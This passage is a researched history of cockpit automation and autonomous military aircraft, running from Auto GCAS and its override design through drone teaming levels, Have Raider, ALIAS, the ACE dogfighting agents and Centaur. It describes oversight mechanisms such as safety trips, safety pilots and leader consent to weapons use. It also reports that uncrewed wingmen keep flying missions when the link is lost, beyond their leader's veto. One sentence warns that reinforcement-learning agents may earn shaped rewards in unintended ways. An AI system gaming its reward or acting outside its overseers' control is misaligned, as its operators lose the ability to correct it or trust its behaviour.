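The override was harder to get right than the off switch. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, relays Skoog's account of the early tests, in which pilots insisted on final authority and the team let them override the autopilot at any time. The team then found that if a pilot steered the wrong way for 0.3 seconds, the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In the 45-degree example, the aircraft would lose about 53 metres (175 feet) during a pause of that length, and more if the pilot pushed the wrong way. Skoog concluded that total override reduced protection. A pilot who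 knows about something missing from the map, such as a new mast, needs a way to intervene, but a disoriented pilot could use the same control.

Because of how its rules are ranked, the system will let some aircraft crash. It may not act when its data are unreliable, and it can't help when the aircraft is too low or slow to recover. Aircraft without the system also remain at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two F-16 pilots who died after becoming disoriented in November and December 2014, one over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on approach to a base in the Middle East. The Air Force had begun installing the system only that September, so the deaths are better evidence of the harm done by delay than of a fault in the software. Koltai and colleagues heard rumors that the system had failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved had never carried it.

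### Collisions between aircraft

The same engineers tried to extend the idea to midair collisions, which happen mostly during air combat practice. Lockheed Martin (2003) announced that five pilots had made 287 test runs against simulated targets in six F-16 flights in June 2003. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, or Auto ACAS, consistently prevented collisions that year. But data links failed at times, pilots did not always find the manoeuvres acceptable, and the software could not handle very rapid changes in the aircraft's relative positions.

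*Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) explains that avoiding another aircraft is harder than avoiding mapped terrain because the other pilot may turn at any moment. Each aircraft predicts up to three escape manoeuvres and broadcasts them. The software on every aircraft scores the combinations, up to 81 for four aircraft, and looks for the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart. It then calculates a cone of space that each aircraft might occupy around its chosen path. When two cones touch, both aircraft manoeuvre, usually for two or three seconds.

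The rules follow the same order as those for ground collision avoidance. Training rules already keep fighters 500 feet apart, so the system must wait until they are closer than they would come in an ordinary exercise. It also stays inactive in close formation. If the cones already overlap when the software checks them, it does not request a manoeuvre, since a badly coordinated one could cause a collision. Turner and colleagues argued for "partial protection that pilots will accept and use" over complete protection that they would reject. They intended the system for training and did not require it on operational missions.

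Progress toward service has been slower for the combined air and ground system. When a national commission on military aviation safety urged the services to give such systems more priority, AFRL described the combined system as still near transition. By then the ground system had saved 11 pilots. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) describes the combined system as developed but names no fleet that uses it.

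### Why pilots accepted this override

Auto GCAS's narrow scope removed the fear that it would misjudge a healthy pilot. It checks only whether the aircraft can still miss the ground, and no pilot wants to hit the ground. The worry about climbing into missile range also matters much less, because the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash. But the scope was just as narrow during the years of fierce resistance, so it can't by itself explain why that resistance eased.

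The timing of the recovery explains more of why pilots accepted it. Test pilots ranked freedom from false alarms first among their reasons for trust, and the team had measured what pilots would tolerate before it settled the design. A recovery that starts after an alert pilot would have pulled up takes away almost no decision that the pilot still wanted to make. It is also brief, so the pilot soon regains every other choice about the mission. Auto ACAS suggests that timing matters a great deal, because pilots objected to some of its manoeuvres even though they were shorter still and the system's scope was narrow.

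The decision to install the system followed from accident figures and a Pentagon target, before there were any visible saves. The saves probably help to explain why pilots leave it on. The first F-16 save, over Syria, brought good publicity within months of the system's introduction, and in 2020 the system rescued two unconscious pilots over Nevada, as Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* reports. Test pilots and engineers at Edwards met another survivor, a foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. Few other kinds of automation produce a surviving pilot and a cockpit video as proof that they worked. When automation chooses a better route or times a decoy well, nobody can be sure what would have happened without it.

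## Directing uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit, 2000 to 2018

Auto GCAS takes the controls for a few seconds, and the pilot flies the aircraft the rest of the time. An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, has no pilot aboard, so engineers who wanted a pilot in another aircraft to command it had to decide who or what would fly it.

Operators on the ground already flew drones remotely, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that keeping one on station around the clock takes some 200 people and a continuous high-bandwidth connection. The delay between a control input and its effect can also make the aircraft respond too late. If the signal's round trip takes one second, a drone flying at 250 metres per second travels 250 metres before its operator sees the result of a correction. A pilot flying nearby could use a direct radio link with much less delay, but an enemy could jam it, and the pilot would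 have to control the drone while flying another aircraft.

Software therefore had to take over the stick-and-throttle flying before a pilot could direct uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit. That left open what kind of order the pilot would give instead, and how much detail the software would have to fill in.

### Five levels of access to a drone

In 2002 NATO ratified STANAG 4586, a standard that lets one country's control stations work with another's drones. It has five levels of interoperability (Defense Update, *STANAG 4586*), and each level from 3 upward adds to the one below (Federation of American Scientists, *Interoperability Levels*). NATO intended the levels for ground stations, but people commonly apply them to cockpits too, according to *Manned-Unmanned Teaming of Aircraft* (McLaughlin, 2013), a review for Canada's defence research agency.

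| Level | What a helicopter crew gains | What the drone's ground operator still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drone's pictures or other data, passed on by someone else | Flies the drone, controls its payload, launches and recovers it |
| 2 | The same data directly from the drone | Flies the drone, controls its payload, launches and recovers it |
| 3 | Control of the payload, such as a camera | Flies, launches and recovers the drone |
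| 4 | Control of the drone's flight | Launches and recovers the drone |
| 5 | Control of launch and recovery | Nothing, unless the crew hands a task back |

These levels divide control between two groups of people, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scale divides it between a person and a computer. A crew with level 4 control might set every waypoint or only name a destination, so the level does not show how much the software decides.

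NATO's levels also do not reliably show who may fire a weapon. Army News Service's *Apache-UAV Teaming Combines ‘Best Capabilities of Man, Machine’* (2014) describes level 3 as the level at which an Apache pilot can fire a drone's missile, but NATO's definition mentions only the payload. If a missile counts as payload, level 3 covers both turning a camera and firing a weapon.

### How Apache crews used the levels

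The U.S. Army's early trials started at level 4. In 2001 an Apache crew controlled a Hunter drone and its cameras for 76 minutes, using decision aids from the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. The crew set waypoints to send the drone to the target area, pointed its camera at the targets and sent the video to people on the ground. McLaughlin found few records of the trial and thought it highly likely, but not certain, that these results came from it. In 2006 an Apache crew used the Hunter's laser to mark targets for Hellfire missiles fired from the helicopter.

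Regular units started lower on the scale. Van Riper, the Army's product manager for Apache sensors, wrote in *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability* (2014) that the older AH-64D had level 2, while the newer AH-64E had levels 3 and 4 at ranges of more than 50 kilometres. Both systems had deployed in support of the war in Afghanistan.

During operational tests at Fort Irwin, California, in 2012, AH-64E crews consistently received video from a Gray Eagle drone but had some difficulty gaining and keeping control of its sensor, according to McLaughlin. The evaluators asked the Army to find out why the link dropped. In tests at Fort Irwin in 2013, a crew needed only the video from a Gray Eagle to direct artillery onto a target. Van Riper reports that they did so without leaving their assembly area, while the drone was more than 100 kilometres away.

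Sources disagree about when Apache units gained the higher levels. Shephard Media's *MUM-TX ready for fielding on Apache Echo models* reports that the Army's Apaches were still at level 2, with levels 3 and 4 due as soon as 2020. Perhaps the earlier equipment offered those levels but crews seldom used them.

Lieutenant Colonel Ed Vedder, whose battalion was the first to demonstrate the AH-64E with the Gray Eagle, described to Army News Service how a crew took control of the drone. The pilot drew waypoints and asked for level 4. Once that was granted, the drone would follow the route, and the pilot could set its speed or orbit and have its sensor point at a particular map square when it reached a checkpoint. The pilot usually held level 4 only briefly, and the ground operator kept all five levels throughout.

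Vedder's pilots were comfortable working this way after eight hours in a simulator and four hours of live training. He said they still usually let the ground operators fly the drone because the operators were so good at it. Another pilot valued a controller who was "not chasing every shiny object". The Apache crews could have taken more control but often preferred to leave the work to a trained person who had no helicopter to fly. A fighter pilot whose wingman had no ground operator would have to leave that work to software.

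Firing a drone's weapons from another aircraft was already possible by then. In December 2004, at Yuma Proving Ground, an uncrewed Vigilante helicopter fired four unguided rockets while controlled from a console aboard a Huey helicopter flying in loose formation with it.

DARPA's Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft program would have given software much more of the mission. It had no dedicated ground station, and its aircraft were to plan missions in flight and consult a human only to receive tasks and get final permission to use weapons. The program ended in 2005 after the Army withdrew its funding.

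### Calling a play or naming a goal

A busy pilot directing a drone that has no ground operator needs to give orders quickly, but with enough detail for software to act on. Christopher Miller, who had led the design of the helicopter associate's cockpit manager, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed the playbook as a way to give such orders. The pilot and the software share a model of the possible tasks, in which each play breaks down into successively smaller tasks, so a short call can stand for a long list of instructions.

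Suppose a play called "watch the crossing" consists of flying to a river crossing, choosing an orbit, pointing the camera and reporting any vehicles. A pilot under pressure names the play and the crossing, and the software fills in the rest. With more time, the pilot can set some of the play's details, for instance by requiring an orbit west of the river, and the software must then plan within that limit. Before a flight, people can use the same model in far more detail to write new plays.

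The pilot therefore chooses how much to delegate each time by deciding how many details to specify. Under the British PACT scheme, by contrast, the pilot set a level of authority for each task. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions and argued that such delegation could improve performance while keeping the pilot's workload manageable.

Axel Schulte's group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the university behind CASSY and CAMA, concentrated on orders that state a goal. The crew assigns a task, such as scouting a landing site, and software aboard the drone works out the steps. The two approaches overlap, since a play can include a goal and a task can come with limits, but a play relies more on a method worked out beforehand, while a goal leaves the software to find one. Giving the drone a goal should help in situations that nobody foresaw, though the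 pilot may find it harder to predict what the drone will do.

From 2007 the Munich researchers tested crewed-uncrewed teaming with the German defence procurement office, the company ESG and the German aerospace centre. According to McLaughlin, the program aimed to let a two-person helicopter crew control three drones at levels 4 and 5. Each year the team held simulator tests or demonstrations, with further technical tests on a UH-1D helicopter. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which the American helicopter team had used at Mesa, and tested how well crews understood the situation.

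In 2010 an uncrewed helicopter flew a representative mission with the group's software aboard, and the system combined its images into maps in real time. In 2011 German Army pilots flew many demanding simulated missions in which the situation kept changing. The team also tried selected functions aboard very small drones, using a ground station in place of the helicopter.

The program's tests showed that teaming had potential, but that the crew's workload was hard to get right. This is predictable, because a crew directing three drones could be fully occupied if each needed frequent instructions, or unaware of what the drones were doing if they needed none. Some flight tests reached level 4, but McLaughlin reports that the Tiger attack helicopter would probably stay at level 3 for the time being, because the drones needed more autonomy and the higher levels raised certification problems.

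The Munich group later built a planner for joint helicopter and drone missions that used "mixed initiative", meaning either the crew or the software may start a change to the plan. The crew then does not have to notice every problem before planning begins.

### One order in the 2004 trial

In June 2004 DARPA tested task-based orders from an F-15E fighter to a T-33 trainer at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The T-33 stood in for the drone and carried Boeing's electronics for uncrewed combat aircraft. Boeing (2004) reported that the weapon systems officer in the F-15E's back seat directed the T-33 through a series of manoeuvres without a ground controller. A pilot and another crew member rode in the T-33 in case the system failed, according to MIT News' *MIT team guides airplane remotely using spoken English*.

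Schouwenaars (2006), in *Safe Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains the system from the point of view of the student who wrote its route-planning software. One of his sample orders tells the drone to go to a location called Echo-Charlie 5 in minimum time, search the region for threats and wait for instructions. The system handled an order of this kind as follows:

1. The officer pressed a preset key on a laptop that stood for an English sentence. Boeing and MIT both described voice commands, but Schouwenaars says the team could not afford to include voice recognition.
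2. Language software picked out names such as "Echo-Charlie 5", worked out the structure of the sentence and converted it into nine numbers. The first identified the type of command and the other eight carried the details, which went to the T-33 by radio.
3. A scheduler added the task to the end of the T-33's list, or altered the current task if the officer had asked for a change. It then sent back an acknowledgement.
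4. The scheduler turned the task into waypoints, with conditions for entering and leaving a rectangular search area.
5. The route software calculated a path to each waypoint and kept recalculating it during the flight.
6. The T-33's flight controls carried out the resulting commands for heading, speed and rate of turn.

The fifth step contained most of the decisions that the officer had left open. The software first needed a model of how the T-33 responded to commands. In each horizontal direction, it used

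acceleration = (k × commanded velocity − actual velocity) ÷ τ

where k is a gain estimated from simulations and τ is the time constant, typically about 9.7 seconds. With k close to 1, the aircraft completes about 63 percent of a requested change in velocity in that time. For tasks with sharp turns, the software planned in steps of 10 seconds.

The software then searched for the series of commands that would get the T-33 to its destination soonest without breaking its speed limits or entering a no-fly zone. It used mixed-integer linear programming, a method that combines whole-number variables with continuous ones. The whole-number variables represented choices between separate options, such as passing a zone on the left or the right, and the continuous ones represented quantities such as speed.

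Computing a path took about 1 second, and the controls took another 1.2 seconds to respond. The software therefore planned from where the aircraft would be 2.2 seconds later, which was about 1,000 feet ahead at 450 feet per second.

The software also kept a fallback in case its next calculation failed. It had data on obstacles only within 9 miles, so a path that looked clear could later turn out to be blocked. Every plan therefore had to end in a circle, to the left or right, that was clear of known obstacles and in which the T-33 could wait. If the software found no better path, the aircraft could follow its last plan into the circle. The guarantee depended on the assumption that obstacles within the 9-mile range did not move.

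The scenario divided the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which task to order | F-15E officer, from a preset library |
| Which task to do next | Scheduler, in list order |
| Which side of a no-fly zone to pass | Route software |
| When to turn, and how fast to fly | Route software, within set limits |
| How to avoid an unexpected threat | Route software, which then notified the F-15E |
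| Which object to photograph as a possible target | T-33's software, in the planned scenario |
| Whether to attack it | F-15E crew |
| Whether to override the guidance in an emergency | Ground operators monitoring the test |

The route software had advance permission to make detours, and the officer learned of each one afterwards. Most of the aircrew who assessed Britain's Mission Management Aid had refused to allow this in their own aircraft. Crews can accept it more easily for a drone because they are not aboard, but a bad detour can still ruin the mission or put the drone in another aircraft's way.

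The task list also included "Attack Target", so the order format allowed an attack to be delegated. The attack stayed with the F-15E because the designers had written the scenario that way.

MIT News described the guidance system's performance as flawless, which supports the claim that the software could turn a short order into a flown route. That performance does not show whether a lone pilot could have managed the drone, because the person giving the orders sat behind the pilot and did not have to fly the F-15E.

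### When the fast link failed

A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link usually follows a fixed routine. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of a drone that flies a triangular pattern until its fuel nears the minimum, then returns to base. The routine is predictable, but it ends the mission and would be dangerous for a drone flying close beside another aircraft.

The California Institute of Technology's part of the 2004 trial dealt with that danger. *UAV as a Reliable Wingman* (2007) describes a flight in which the T-33 held formation while the F-15 pilot manoeuvred. The experimenters then imposed the loss of the fast link, and the T-33 carried out a "lost wingman" procedure, moving further from the F-15 and trying to regain contact.

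*Verification of an Autonomous Reliable Wingman using CCL* (Waydo and Klavins, 2006) describes a fast link between the two aircraft, which carried each one's position and motion, and a slow link, which carried commands. If the fast link failed, the aircraft used the slow one to coordinate their separation. The researchers analysed this procedure with temporal logic, a branch of mathematics for proving that something will always, eventually or never happen. Part of the code they had checked then commanded the T-33, while the F-15 pilot followed the same procedure from written flight instructions.

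The pilot therefore knew in advance what the software would do, and the software could operate on the assumption that the pilot would do the matching part. The procedure's safety still depended on both following it and on the slow link continuing to work, and an enemy would have good reason to jam that link.

### Have Raider: planning the attack as well as the route

British researchers tried a similar arrangement in March 2007, when a Tornado fast jet acted as the command aircraft for a crewed BAC 1-11 airliner that stood in for a drone. In later tests called Have Raider, Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Research Laboratory used the VISTA, an F-16 that can imitate other aircraft in flight, as a substitute for an uncrewed combat aircraft.

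In Have Raider I in 2015, the VISTA flew in formation with another F-16, left to make a ground attack, then rejoined its leader. Lockheed Martin (2017) said the software worked with the company's automatic collision avoidance systems.

*Lockheed's Skunk Works Demos Autonomy For Unmanned Loyal Wingman* (2017) reports that the team tried several ways to give orders. The lead pilot could control the VISTA directly through the F-16's up-front controls or select a planned mission, which the VISTA would fly before assessing the damage and returning. The engineers also programmed it to recognise a wing flash, in which a pilot rolls 90 degrees and back to signal without a radio. Depending on the phase of the mission, the VISTA would respond by changing its place in the formation.

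The wing flash resembles the intent inference of the Pilot's Associate, since in both cases software acts on how a pilot flies. But pilots already use the wing flash as a deliberate signal, so the software has much less to infer. It could still mistake a similar roll by the leader for the signal.

Have Raider II, a two-week series of flights in March 2017, moved planning onto the aircraft. The operator gave the software objectives and priorities, and the software planned a ground attack with the aircraft and weapons available, deciding which tasks came first and how to carry them out. In the 2004 trial, the software had found a route for a task the officer ordered. In Have Raider II, it also made some of the tactical choices.

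The testers then disrupted the plan. When an unexpected missile site appeared, the software had to reduce the aircraft's exposure to it and still complete the attack. When a type of weapon became unavailable, the software had to find another way to achieve the objective. Lockheed Martin said the software also managed route deviations and lost communications.

The conditions were easier than the description may suggest. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own*, the lead "aircraft" was on the ground and the missile sites were simulated. The VISTA received a message that its leader had detected the first site. The test therefore covered how the software responded to a threat, but did not require it to find one in noisy or misleading sensor data.

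Experienced pilots at the Test Pilot School also flew the same missions without knowing what threats would appear or how the software had dealt with them. Shawn Whitcomb, Lockheed Martin's program manager, said during the formal evaluation that the computer could follow the rules for a mission perfectly. That is useful in a wingman, but it does not show that the software made better decisions, because a human pilot might do better by departing from a rule that no longer suits the situation. Lockheed Martin said that some functions could enter service quickly and others would take years.

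Have Raider differed most from the older routine in how it handled a broken link. The VISTA was to continue the mission as planned and rejoin the network when communications returned, whereas an ordinary drone would have circled and gone home. The leader's last order therefore matters much more, because while the link is down the leader can't approve a new plan, veto it or call the aircraft back, and only the limits set beforehand apply.

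Air & Space Forces Magazine predicts that future flight leaders will supervise uncrewed wingmen loosely but will verify and consent to any use of weapons. Under that arrangement, a wingman that lost its link on the way to a target could replan its route and fly the attack run, but it could release a weapon only if the leader had already consented.

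## Machine-learning pilots in crewed test aircraft, 2015 to 2026

Engineers could let software fly an aircraft long before they would have trusted it alone, because a pilot aboard could take over. DARPA used this arrangement in two programs. The Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) automated ordinary flying from takeoff to landing. Air Combat Evolution (ACE) began with dogfighting, using software that had learned to fight by trial and error in simulation.

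### ALIAS: ordinary flying under supervision

DARPA describes ALIAS as a removable kit for existing aircraft that would let them fly with smaller crews. The kit was to carry out a whole mission, including the response to a system failure, while the crew supervised it by touch and voice. Work formally began in 2014 with two contractors, according to TWZ's *Army Chopper Pilots Fly With Digital Co-Pilot*. Aurora Flight Sciences put a robot in the cockpit of a light aircraft, while Sikorsky connected its Matrix system to an aircraft's existing controls. In January 2017, DARPA chose Sikorsky to continue alone.

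On 17 October 2018, U.S. Army pilots flew Sikorsky's modified S-76B helicopter at Fort Eustis, Virginia. Until then, only the company's test pilots had flown it. DARPA (2018) reported that the pilot in the demonstration had first used the system's tablet only three days earlier, and that the helicopter adjusted its landing to avoid a vehicle and then hovered motionless for several minutes. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Pilots Fly Autonomous Sikorsky Helicopter* (2018) lists the functions the crew tried: takeoff and landing, avoiding wires and towers, choosing a safe landing zone, and flying low behind trees.

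The crews first handed over moving the controls, along with a few small decisions about obstacles and landing spots. They still decided where to go and why. They entered these decisions on the tablet and could change them in flight. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had divided the work almost the other way round, advising on tactics and leaving the flying to the crew.

Sikorsky then moved the system to a Black Hawk, which flew at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, on 5 February 2022 with nobody aboard. In 2025 a soldier with no pilot training commanded a medical evacuation from inside the helicopter, according to Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). Someone without pilot training can redirect the aircraft but can't fly it by hand if something goes wrong, and so has less power to correct the software than the Army pilots had in 2018.

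The Army received its own Black Hawk with the system in March 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Completes Integration of MATRIX Autonomy Suite* (2026) calls that aircraft experimental, so the Army was still testing the system twelve years after the program began.

### How software learned to dogfight

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulation and receives points for good results and penalties for bad ones. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action for each situation, to score higher. Engineers do not have to write the manoeuvres themselves.

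DARPA tested the method on air combat in the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how the laboratory trained its own most advanced opponent through self-play:

1. The newest version of the software fights frozen copies of earlier versions. The stronger copies appear more often, but weaker ones stay in the pool so that the software meets varied opponents.
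2. When the newest version wins often enough, the system adds a copy of it to the pool.
3. The system also makes the task slightly harder, moving it closer to a full dogfight, and training continues.

Raising the difficulty in stages helps because a dogfight yields a true score only at the end, which gives the software little guidance about which of its many actions were useful. Engineers can award points along the way for behaviour that experts consider good, but DeMay and colleagues warn that the software may then earn those points in ways nobody intended.

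Eight teams entered the contest. In August 2020 the winning company, Heron Systems, faced a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's software won all five fights, mostly with very accurate gunfire as the aircraft first met. In the last fight Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the turn.

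The software received perfect information about both aircraft, which no fighter has in combat, so it never had to find its opponent or guess where the opponent was heading. The simulations in which AI beat human pilots also had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The contest showed that software could quickly learn precise manoeuvring and shooting, but not how much of that skill would carry over to an aircraft that overloading could damage.

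### From the simulator to the X-62A

ACE started in 2019, and DARPA planned to move its software from simulators to small drones and then to full-size jets. DARPA skipped the drones because the Air Force had upgraded the VISTA, the F-16 that had stood in for the uncrewed wingman in Have Raider. The aircraft, now called the X-62A, could run software agents, programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal, from different developers.

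AFRL counted 12 flights with agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, all against simulated opponents. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) describes how control passed to the software:

1. A specially trained F-16 instructor in the rear seat flies the aircraft to the right height and speed.
2. The person in the front seat loads a simulation of a standard F-16's handling, and the pilot engages it.
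3. The person in front uses a tablet to load an agent and select a test.
4. One of them presses a button, and the agent takes control.
5. The rear-seat pilot can shut the agent off at any moment, which restores the ordinary F-16 controls.

In September 2023 an agent fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their combined closing speed, they would have met in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who needed 2 seconds to recognise a mistake and respond would have been too late, so the tests could not depend on human reactions alone.

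### Three sets of limits

The first set of limits was part of the agent's training, and engineers added the aircraft's structural limits before live flights began. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, by one of its engineers, lists two conditions for stopping a fight: descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The company wanted its agents to commit almost no safety violations, win more than 90 percent of the fights they began with an advantage, and lose fewer than 10 percent of those they began on the defensive.

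In live flights, pilots reported that the agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, a problem that these targets had not caught. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and Shield AI's engineers added it to the training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately. Training gave the agent a strong tendency to follow the rule, but nobody could guarantee that an agent with millions of adjustable values would follow it in every situation.

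The X-62A therefore had a second set of limits outside the agent, called "safety trips". These predate the AI tests by more than two decades and monitor over 200 quantities. When one approaches its limit, the system disconnects whatever experimental software is flying, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the aircraft still seems to be getting into trouble for a moment before it slowly recovers.

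Like Auto GCAS, the safety trips do not have to infer intent, so engineers could trust them without understanding the agent. But the trips transfer control from software to a human, while Auto GCAS transfers it from the pilot to software.

The third protection was the safety pilot, who had an independent switch to disconnect the agent. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use it during the dogfights, and ACE's manager said they had not needed to take control in the flights leading up to them either. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the agents never made a dangerous move. The official account gives no count of automatic safety trips, and the Air Force classified the outcome of the fights.

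The team kept changing the agents during the test flights, so a clean record for one version is weak evidence about a version loaded the next day. Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In one four-week period, developers also adjusted as many as 8 million values in each agent's neural network, according to The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024).

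Gray said that every test was officially "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance* reports a different assessment from panellist Andrew van Timmeren of the defence company Anduril, who said that reviewers rated the airworthiness risk of uncrewed aircraft, and especially of the ACE demonstrations, as high. The two judgements differ partly because Gray was describing an agent protected by safety trips and a trained pilot. Without a pilot, the agent's own reliability matters much more.

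Safety trips also have a practical drawback, because each one ends the agent's control of the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a gentler method, tested on the X-62A in September 2024. As the aircraft neared a limit, software smoothly blended the incoming commands with commands from a backup controller. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. Because a human was flying, the tests did not establish how an agent would behave when the software kept altering its commands.

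### Measuring whether pilots trusted the agent

ACE's longer-term aim was to let a pilot manage the wider battle while software flew the close fight. This would help only if the pilot didn't constantly check the software, but a pilot who trusted it too much to check at all could miss a fatal error. The program therefore tried to measure the pilot's trust in the software while the pilot was busy, because questionnaires after landing depend on memory.

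Researchers did not need a finished agent to begin. According to Johns Hopkins APL, test pilots sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer wearing physiological sensors while another pilot in the cockpit flew combat manoeuvres and played the part of the AI. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) reports an experiment in which nine pilots each flew nine combat scenarios. They worked on a mission-management task and monitored the autonomy at the same time. The researchers recorded three possible signs of distrust:

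- how often the pilot disengaged the autonomy
- how the pilot's gaze divided between checking it and doing other work
- how hard the pilot was working mentally

These signs agreed with conventional questionnaires well enough to be promising. But the researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot trusted the autonomy too much, too little or about the right amount, because that also depends on how good the autonomy is.

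*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a definition that compares three probabilities: the pilot's chance of success when flying by hand (P_man), the agent's chance of success (P_auto), and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance of success (P_trust).

- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot would win 60 percent of fights flying by hand and the agent would win 50 percent. A pilot who believes the agent would win 80 percent trusts it too much and leaves it in control when taking over would be better. If the agent would instead win 75 percent but the pilot believes it would win only 40 percent, the pilot takes over and lowers the chance of winning. Under this definition, an inaccurate estimate does no harm if it still leads to the right choice about who should fly.

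Taylor's team tried to correct bad estimates with cues in a helmet display. Pilots found it useful to see whether the agent classified itself as attacking, neutral or defending. A second cue estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but that number was hard to compute, and an unreliable estimate would mislead pilots about the agent.

Later work focused on where the pilot was looking. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, flew pilots through live combat manoeuvres with and without an aid that helped them divide their attention. With the aid, the pilots did better on their other tasks, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The agents' control of the aircraft was simulated, so the extra trust can't be compared with the reliability of a real agent.

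Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, gave a more public sign of confidence by riding in the X-62A while an agent fought a crewed F-16 (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*). ACE needed pilots to trust the software while also running a battle, which Kendall did not have to do.

### Four arrangements with an autonomous pilot

A crew member who works with an autonomous pilot may not be a pilot. In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues asked 27 people to act as intelligence analysts aboard a simulated patrol aircraft off San Diego. They had to find enemy ships among fishing boats and cargo vessels. To classify a ship, they had to bring the aircraft close to it, but flying too close to an enemy ship put the aircraft within weapons range.

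Each participant worked with the autonomous pilot in four modes, at two levels of task load. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour one mode.

| Mode | What the autonomous pilot did | Authority over the route | Responsibility for avoiding enemy weapons | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flew a set pattern, and always diverted to points the person chose | Person | Person | Neutral |
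| Collaborative | Accepted or refused the person's points without explanation | Shared | Person | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | Suggested ways round enemy weapons, and avoided them by itself if the person did nothing | Person | Shared | Clear favourite |
| Search optimization | Suggested better search patterns on request | Person | Person | Neutral |

The favourite mode worked much like a veto for a single hazard. People kept full authority over navigation, but the aircraft stayed out of danger even if they were too busy to respond. They said this freed them to plan further ahead. In the mode they disliked, the autonomous pilot could refuse their route, but they remained responsible for avoiding enemy weapons.

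Participants said they disliked it because it gave no explanation. The study can't separate that complaint from a dislike of being refused, because no mode both refused a route and explained why. Agbeyibor and colleagues also acknowledge that their design limited comparisons between the modes, that later studies would need heavier task loads to isolate any effect on the mission, and that participants' backgrounds were unbalanced. Participants without AI experience tended to be less satisfied. The results are therefore good evidence of what people preferred in this task, but they only weakly indicate which arrangement works best.

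### Centaur flies, and the pilot is told when to fire

The German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a machine-learning agent called Centaur on three flights over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June 2025. It flew in a Gripen E, a production fighter rather than a special research aircraft. Centaur had trained by self-play, and one Helsing executive estimated that by the third flight it had the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience.

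The tests concerned combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it decided how to manoeuvre, using data from the Gripen's own sensors. On the third flight, its opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle. A radar aircraft supplied further target data, which the testers cut off in some runs to test how Centaur performed without it.

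Centaur handled the steering, which changes from second to second, while the pilot kept the single decision to fire. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur "gave fire commands to the pilot", while Saab (2025) says that it "cued the pilot to fire". Despite Helsing's word "commands", these were recommendations to use simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

That division gives the pilot less independence than it may seem to. Centaur chose the approach and so determined which shots were available and when. A pilot who has been doing other work may have only a few seconds to judge the cue and may not know enough about the preceding manoeuvres to reject it.

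### Ordinary F-16s and real sensors

The X-62A's early agents had an easier job than Centaur in one respect, their test conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the aircraft's tests did not include real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative opponents.

The Air Force began to fill the first of those gaps in April 2026, when agents used live infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A toward another aircraft. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. Earlier that year, Lockheed Martin had announced more than 100 test points in which its agent flew the aircraft to evade missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) notes that pilots were aboard to disengage the agent.

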